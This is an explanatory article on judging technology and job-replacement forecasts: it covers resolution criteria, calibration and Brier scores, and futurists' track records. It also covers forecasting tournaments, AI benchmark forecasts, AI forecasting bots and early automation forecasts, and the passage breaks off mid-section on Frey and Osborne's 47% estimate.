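# Forecasting whether technology will replace jobs and industries: intuition, track records, base rates and stated uncertainty

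## What makes a forecast disciplined, and how is it scored?

A technology forecast predicts what a machine or method will be able to do, how widely people will use it, or what will change because they do. Job replacement forecasts predict that a technology will take over an occupation or make a whole industry unnecessary. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now their main subject, and executives, researchers and investors often make them with great confidence. Meteorologists, psychologists and statisticians have spent decades working out how to write a forecast that can be checked and how to grade the forecaster once the outcome is known.

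Most public claims about jobs are too vague to grade. An invented example is "AI will replace most paralegals within five years." (Paralegals do legal work, such as searching records and drafting documents, under a lawyer's supervision.) Although this claim has a rough deadline, a grader would have to guess whether it covers only the United States, whether a paralegal has been replaced if she keeps her job but a program does her drafting, and whether "most" means 51% of jobs or 90% of hours. The grader also couldn't tell whether the speaker was 60% or 99% sure. If 40% of the jobs were gone after five years, the speaker could call the forecast nearly right and a critic could call it wrong, and the wording wouldn't settle the dispute.

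Here is a version that a stranger could check: "There is a 15% probability that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will put paralegal employment for May 2031 at less than half its figure for May 2026." Both the claim and the 15% are invented, but the sentence now has a place, a date, a threshold, a source and a degree of belief. Forecasters write down beforehand the rule for deciding whether a forecast came true, which they call its resolution criteria. The US intelligence community sponsored a forecasting tournament that used such rules. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give the example of whether China and North Korea would have a substantial military conflict during 2014. Competitors updated their probability daily until either the conflict occurred or the year ended.

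A checkable rule can leave out some of what people care about. The paralegal version counts jobs but not the causes of their loss, so a recession or a move of the work overseas could make it come true without AI. The same problem affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction platforms have to narrow "reaching AGI" to something verifiable. A narrower target is easier to hit, and they think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from expert surveys. A good criterion therefore stays as close as it can to what people care about, and its author states what it leaves out.

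### Four claims inside the word "replace"

The paralegal claim is vague in large part because "replace" can mean at least four different predictions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the paralegal case | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the machine can do the task | An AI system reviews contracts as accurately as a paralegal | A test on fixed documents, with graders who do not know who did the work |
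| Adoption: firms use it | Most law firms review contracts this way | A survey of firms, or records of use |
| Occupational decline: the occupation shrinks | Far fewer people work as paralegals | Employment statistics |
| Industry replacement: the industry disappears | Clients no longer buy legal services from law firms | Revenue and number of firms |

Any of these can hold while the one below it fails. A little arithmetic shows how much that matters. Suppose someone gives 90% to the capability, 70% to wide adoption if the capability arrives, 40% to a halving of the occupation if firms adopt, and 5% to the end of the industry if the occupation halves. Multiplying down the chain gives 90%, 63%, about 25% and about 1%. A speaker who is 90% sure of the first claim, and says "replace" to an audience that hears the third, has conveyed more than three times the confidence they hold. (The chain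 is a simplification. Clients might drop their law firms and use AI directly, in which case the industry could go without ever having adopted the technology.)

Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for AGI between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The wording of a question alone can also change the answer substantially. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also list this pair as an example of how framing shifts survey answers,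 so not all of the 69-year gap can be read as a considered estimate of how long adoption takes.

Even the upper rows of the table are hard to fill with data. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, reports that poor measurement of AI's capabilities and use often limits the economic models used for such predictions.

### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Once a claim has a criterion and a probability, it can count towards a track record. A record can be good in two separate ways. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) explains this using claims to which a person gives an 80% probability. If about 80% of them come true, the person is well calibrated. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, the person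 is underconfident.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three meanings of overconfidence: overrating one's own performance, overrating one's standing relative to others, and holding beliefs with too much precision. The third is the one that matters for forecasts, and it is common. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the experiments up to 1976 and found overconfidence in most tasks. When researchers asked people for a range that the true value had only a 2% chance of falling outside, it fell outside 20 to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters were the exception. They had given daily probabilities for years and seen the results, though the review could not establish that this practice was the reason.

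Economists get feedback too, but it has helped them less. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the experts were on average 53% confident and 23% correct. Even when they said they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used the same long-running survey of forecasters but found that their stated uncertainty roughly matched their errors up to a year ahead, though not beyond that. The paralegal claim looks five years ahead, well outside that range.

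Calibration alone is not very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Forecasters also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

A forecaster can also discriminate well without being well calibrated. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau reported on a set of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained 50% of the time. The forecasts separated wet days from dry ones quite well, but the highest probabilities were far too high. Poor calibration is the lesser fault because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, a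 user can correct it afterwards with statistics (here, by reading "90%" as "50%"), but no such adjustment can add discrimination that the forecasts lack.

### The Brier score

Brier's paper also introduced the usual way of putting both virtues into one number. For a set of N yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

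Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero means certainty that was right every time, and 1 means certainty that was wrong every time. (Brier summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his original version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern figure.)

Suppose a commentator makes 20 claims about technology and jobs, gives each 95%, and 11 come true. The penalty is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 for each claim that comes true and (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 for each that doesn't. The total is 11 × 0.0025 + 9 × 0.9025 = 8.15, and dividing by 20 gives an average of about 0.41. If the commentator had said 55% every time, the penalties would have been 0.2025 and 0.3025, for an average of about 0.25. The gap of 0.16 is due to miscalibration, and it equals the square of the difference between 0.95 and 0.55.

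That result follows from a general identity that Merkle and Hartman set out, in which the Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty depends on the questions, not the forecaster. If a share c of the events happen, it equals c × (1 − c), which here is 0.55 × 0.45. Forecaster C in the table below faces the same 20 claims but separates the more likely ones from the less likely.

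| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for all 20 | 0.248 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.408 |
| B | 55% for all 20 | 0.248 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 |
| C | 80% for ten claims, of which 8 come true; 30% for the other ten, of which 3 come true | 0.248 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

B has an unfair advantage, since nobody knows beforehand that 11 of the 20 will come true, but the advantage is small. Someone who guessed 45% throughout would have scored about 0.26, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. Both beat A comfortably. Brier made the same observation about rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions in his sample, and the real forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale. Repeating the true frequency of 30% would have scored 0.42, and repeating a mistaken 20% would have been only slightly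 worse, at 0.44.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes the score reward honest probabilities. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, they should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². They control only the second term, which is zero when p equals q and grows with any exaggeration or hedging, so they minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe.

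Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Some plausible rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would do best by announcing 100%, because the expected penalty would fall from 0.42 to 0.30. Brier's rule squares the gap, so the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

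Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of questions. Someone who forecast whether each occupation would still exist next year could score close to zero without knowing anything about technology.

### How little one hit or miss proves

A single case is weak evidence for or against a forecaster, though public argument about forecasts tends to focus on one expert who was right or embarrassingly wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that if a person gives 70% to a claim and it turns out false, that does not invalidate the 70%. But if the person gives 70% to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 come true, something is wrong with the estimates.

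Real records lie between those extremes, usually near the small end. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent claims at 90%, there is about a 7% chance that seven or fewer come true and the forecaster looks overconfident through bad luck. Someone whose "90%" claims come true only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right and looking excellent. A hundred such claims would easily distinguish the two forecasters, since the calibrated one would have less than a one in a million chance of getting 70 or fewer right.

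A single miss refutes a forecast only if the forecast was stated with 100% certainty. "AI will replace most paralegals" has no probability attached, so it reads like a 100% claim, although whoever made it might weaken it if questioned.

Small samples are a worse problem for forecasts about AI and jobs, because the claims are not independent. Predictions that AI will replace paralegals, bookkeepers and translators are likely to come true or fail together, depending on how much more reliable AI systems become over the next few years. Twenty such claims may be no better a test of a forecaster than three or four unrelated ones. Few have come due, so there is little evidence for judging anyone's calibration. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

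Selection also makes forecasters hard to judge. If a thousand people each make a bold claim with a 5% chance of coming true, about fifty will be right, and interviewers will invite those fifty back. The remedy is to look at all of a person's predictions, including the ones that failed.

### Where the probability comes from

Scoring doesn't determine which number a forecaster should write down. Forecasters often choose one by informal extrapolation, which means continuing a trend by feel, with no stated measure, model or margin of error. For example, a lawyer sees a program draft a clause that it got wrong a year ago and concludes that paralegals will be gone in five years. Trend extrapolation is a more disciplined method that continues a measured quantity by a stated rule and attaches an error range tested on past data. But the Communications of the ACM column *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't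 Predict the Future*, which counts it among the simplest forecasting models, warns that most trends break down over longer periods because they eventually reach a limit.

Another source is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For the paralegal claim, a forecaster could ask how many occupations of similar size have ever halved within five years. It is hard to decide which cases are comparable when the technology may be new in kind, but asking the question changes the forecaster's point of view. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) contrast an "internal approach", which works from the details of the case, with an "external approach", which treats the case as one of many. Forecasters now call these the inside view and the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* links the inside view to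 overly optimistic forecasts, because the inside view anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

Kahneman and Tversky explain the mechanism with a building project that finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner discounts it, yet the chance of at least one can be substantial. With ten independent hazards at 5% each, it is 40%. Predicting when technology will replace an occupation is much like predicting when the building will be finished. The system has to be accurate enough, and firms have to trust it and pay for it, all on schedule, but a person who pictures every step vividly may not notice how many there are.

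Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to keep the expert's impression of a case but adjust it towards the average of the reference class, and to adjust it further when outcomes of that kind are hard to predict. They thought base rates give some protection against completely unrealistic forecasts but do not guarantee accurate ones. A forecaster can be badly wrong about the thing that matters despite having a written criterion, a sensible reference class and a well-chosen probability, and someone without any of these can be right.

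According to the Communications of the ACM column, the management writer Peter Drucker studied economic data, the talk of politicians and the mood of Soviet citizens, and concluded in a 1989 book that the Soviet Union would soon fall. It was gone by the end of 1991. Drucker gave neither a date nor a probability, so nobody could have calculated a Brier score for his forecast. The forecast was still correct about one of the largest political events of the century, and a forecaster looking for a base rate would have found no earlier collapse of a nuclear superpower to count.

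## How accurate have forecasts of technology been?

Drucker's forecast is a single success, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are. Researchers have checked lists of predictions by several well-known futurists and often find that between a third and a half came true, though they disagree about whether that is a good result. Some recent forecasters have stated probabilities, which makes their errors easier to measure. They overestimated some technologies, such as carbon capture, and greatly underestimated AI.

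### Long-range predictions and the people who grade them

One of the most famous lists of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published the results of having eight judges with scientific backgrounds grade each item from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). He counted an item as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

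The judges gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and lasers. They gave the worst to human hibernation (which appeared twice), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive missile defence. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about items like new techniques for keeping fit, which almost anything could satisfy.

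Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in the book's forecasts. They gave no probability for each item, but they wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the estimates. That could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought that many had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book's next list contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so everything on the first list should have been above 83%.

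If Kahn and Wiener gave 90% to each of the 100 items and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Even if "very likely" meant only 65%, the score would be 0.29, so they were overconfident on either reading. It is much harder to judge whether 45 correct was a good result, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser thinks the list is most naturally read as a set of predictions.

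Karnofsky judged the same 45% less harshly in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He worked with Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to study people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He asked Arb Research, a research group, to grade the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

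| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Same share for difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

These percentages are less certain than they appear. Asimov's share could be anywhere from 35% to 56%, depending on how many of his 14 ambiguous predictions are counted as right. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

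Karnofsky agrees that past futurists were overconfident, but he believes they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, since he was defending his own argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, but it is fair to separate overconfidence from the ability to make useful predictions. A list of predictions with a 45% hit rate can help someone decide which possibilities deserve attention. If its author presents every item as nearly certain, though, it can mislead a student deciding whether to train as a paralegal.

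Graders disagree most sharply about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author known for predicting ever faster technological progress. His supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as correct within a year or two. A critic who checked a Wikipedia list cited in support of that figure put the accuracy at 7%. Two larger gradings that Karnofsky cites, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, fall in between. The predictions about 2009 were true about as often as false, while those about 2019 were false almost three times as often as true.

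Vague wording can lead two people to score the same predictions at 7% and 86%. Suppose a futurist had written in 1999 that computers would translate speech by 2009 (an invented example). A generous grader would look for one working product, while a strict grader would ask whether many people relied on it. The first would be grading capability and the second adoption, two of the claims that the word "replace" also combines.

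The choice of predictions matters as much as the wording. Admirers tend to collect striking successes and critics absurd failures, so Arb tried to gather every prediction it could find. Easy predictions also raise a hit rate. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that probably impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. Karnofsky mentions two other studies of old forecasts, with overall accuracies of 76% and 37%, but nobody can tell which forecasters were better without knowing how hard the questions were.

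Looking at many people's answers to one question avoids some of these problems. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. The most common answer, from both experts and non-experts, was 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and older ones that had already failed. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so the study could not determine who was right. But if people predict the same wait no matter what year it is, they are probably not basing their answers on much evidence about AI.

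### Hit rates without probabilities

Forecasters can avoid many of these arguments by deciding in advance how to grade their predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each includes a named event, a threshold or a deadline, and the next year's edition grades all of them without changing the wording. Of the 69 predictions graded by 2026, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, which is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

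This is a far better record than most commentators keep, but it doesn't show whether the authors are well calibrated, because they attach no probabilities. The same published record could come from forecasts with very different Brier scores. If partial hits count as misses, 33 predictions came true and 36 did not. If the authors privately gave 90% to every prediction, their Brier score would be 0.43, which is very poor. If they gave 50% to every prediction, they would score 0.25 and be almost perfectly calibrated. If they gave 80% to the 33 that came true and 20% to the other 36, they would score 0.04 and rank among the best forecasters.

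The forecasters argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. They could score higher by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, but readers would learn less. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how unlikely the events were, which a probability beside each prediction would have settled.

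The authors graded their own predictions, which they acknowledge adds some doubt. The predictions from the 2025 edition produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is a success rate of 20% if partial hits get no credit and 45% if they get half. In an analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions, the authors scored 75% on industry and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. This breakdown is less reliable still, because the last two categories had only four predictions each.

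Their forecasts were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. They accept that this was a miss, and they are right to, because a company that reorganises for a change due in one year may suffer badly if the change takes four.

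Many individual predictions about AI have also set dates that were too early. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a grading of public statements, lists as mostly false. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that did not happen in time either.

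The grader found that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI's progress, but pointed out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect AI to be impressive. The sample is therefore better evidence of which claims attract attention than of what informed people believed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When researchers put the same questions to a whole panel, the forecasts about AI erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. They gave probabilities or numerical estimates for 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*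 covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

Four of them were about AI's results on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
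| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One such surprise would prove little, but four in the same direction show that the superforecasters badly underestimated AI. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all of them. They weren't independent, since general improvements in language models helped with all four. If they were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the rest, the chance of all four would be 2.3%. The actual chance implied by the forecasts is somewhere between these two figures.

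By contrast, both superforecasters and domain experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times that amount.

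The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. A forecaster who was consistently optimistic or consistently cautious about technology would not have done well across the tournament.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from luck. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom 3%.

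However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that these rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But an average over 38 questions can hide a rule's worst failures. For example, a forecaster who assumed no change in 2022 would have given AI no chance of a gold medal.

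The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

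The tournament's organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so participants' accuracy on questions about the next three years gave almost no guidance on whose long-run forecasts to believe. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on labour force participation in wealthy countries and one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance of resolving yes, and domain experts gave it 9%.

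### Forecasts of AI one year ahead

People who followed AI closely made much more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far from a representative sample of experts.

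| Question | Level given at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real programming issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
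| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and two were almost exact. Knowing about OpenAI's new model o3 helped some respondents, since it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened. Even so, assuming no change would have produced forecasts that were far off on every benchmark. The largest miss was on Cybench. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI suspects that some ignored the existing trend because the test seemed hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people about cyberattacks.

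A median close to the outcome shows that the group had little bias on that question, but individual respondents may still have been poorly calibrated.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, although the respondents were among the people most bullish about AI. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used an August number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Public concern barely rose, although some of the respondents with the highest forecasts had expected effects on the job market to increase it.

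Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people without expertise.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, made more ambitious forecasts. It described month by month how AI might automate programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimated how fast each measured quantity had moved relative to the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

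The individual predictions varied a great deal in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They admitted that at least one of these was easy because it was already true when they wrote it.

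The figure of 0.65 depends partly on the averaging method. The authors averaged within each category first, because 7 of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 0.75 and the median 0.84. The figure also depends on which forecast is used for coding time horizons, which measure the length of programming task that an AI can complete. These advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model but only 0.66 times the pace of their published graph, which contained an error. Later in 2026 the group estimated overall progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, after dropping some of the older predictions.

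A slower pace can still imply large changes soon. If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation assumes that the scenario has the right sequence of events and is wrong only about their speed, which one year of mostly short-range predictions can't test.

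Together with the 2022 tournament, these results make it hard to defend a general rule that technologists exaggerate or that everyone underestimates AI. The 2022 panel underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture. *AI 2027* and AI Digest's respondents later overestimated progress on the same coding benchmark, though the respondents greatly underestimated revenue. One plausible reason for the contrast between AI and climate technology is that a company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, while cheap hydrogen requires new plants and cheap electricity. Whatever the reason, forecasters can't correct these errors by always adjusting their estimates in the same direction.

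### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and the best are close in accuracy to the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly runs a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Both teams answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score against the professionals in each season. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

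| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much, a difference that luck could easily produce. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten outscored every bot in the summer season. Choosing good bots also matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

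Open competitions have had similar results. De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems then took the top two places in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

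A second comparison is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledged that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

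Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to that old baseline and to the conditions under which superforecasters produced it. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, says they worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. It also suspects that some systems repeat prediction markets' forecasts. In earlier results from the benchmark, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

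The point about copying is serious, because a system that repeats the market adds nothing to it. The objection about the old baseline largely doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, because the professionals make new forecasts every season. Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in those contests as evidence for its view, but that lead had almost disappeared by the spring and summer of 2026.

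This doesn't show that AI systems can forecast technology five or ten years ahead, because the Metaculus questions resolve within months and the 2022 tournament showed no link between short-run accuracy and particular long-run beliefs. But the AI systems' own progress at forecasting was fairly predictable. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend on its benchmark in a straight line and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. It announced likely parity four months before the central date.

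## How have forecasts of job replacement turned out?

The best-known forecasts that technology would eliminate particular jobs have usually set dates that were too early, and several of the occupations they named have since grown. Official projections have often underestimated job losses, predicting small changes for occupations that went on to lose half their jobs. The most alarming forecasts about AI and office work have deadlines between 2027 and 2030, so nobody can check them yet.

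### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the 1950s he had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic, and he expected rapid progress to continue. By 1985 machines were still far from this level of ability. Simon's forecast was only about what machines would be able to do, not about employment.

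In the 1950s and 1960s, many Americans feared that automation would cause mass job losses. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics study by Michael Handel, these fears led to congressional hearings and a multivolume report by a presidential commission. Unemployment then fell to 3.5% in the late 1960s, and concern faded.

Simon's less famous forecast from 1960 turned out much better. He predicted that routine jobs would decline, because computers are best at work that follows rules a programmer can write down. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, point out that economists later found that jobs with many routine tasks had been disappearing since 1980. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had reached a similar conclusion in 1960 from case studies in which a little over 80% of the affected employees did routine work such as filing and keeping records.

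Simon gave no date for the decline of routine jobs, so he could have claimed success whether it took ten years or fifty. His forecast was still useful, because a student choosing a career in 1960 would have learned from it which kinds of office work to avoid. The 1965 forecast covered every job, so it would not have helped the student choose between them.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013) made the most influential modern estimate in *The Future of Employment*, which put about 47% of US employment at risk from computers. Researchers soon applied their figures to dozens of other countries. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) explains how Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%.

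They first chose 70 occupations they felt highly confident about. Machine-learning experts at a workshop in Oxford read descriptions of each occupation's tasks and considered whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do them, assuming plenty of data was available. The group gave an occupation a 1 if they thought all its tasks could be automated and a 0 otherwise. They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including paralegals, accountants, taxi drivers and fast-food cooks, and a 0 to the rest, including surgeons, judges, plumbers and waiters.

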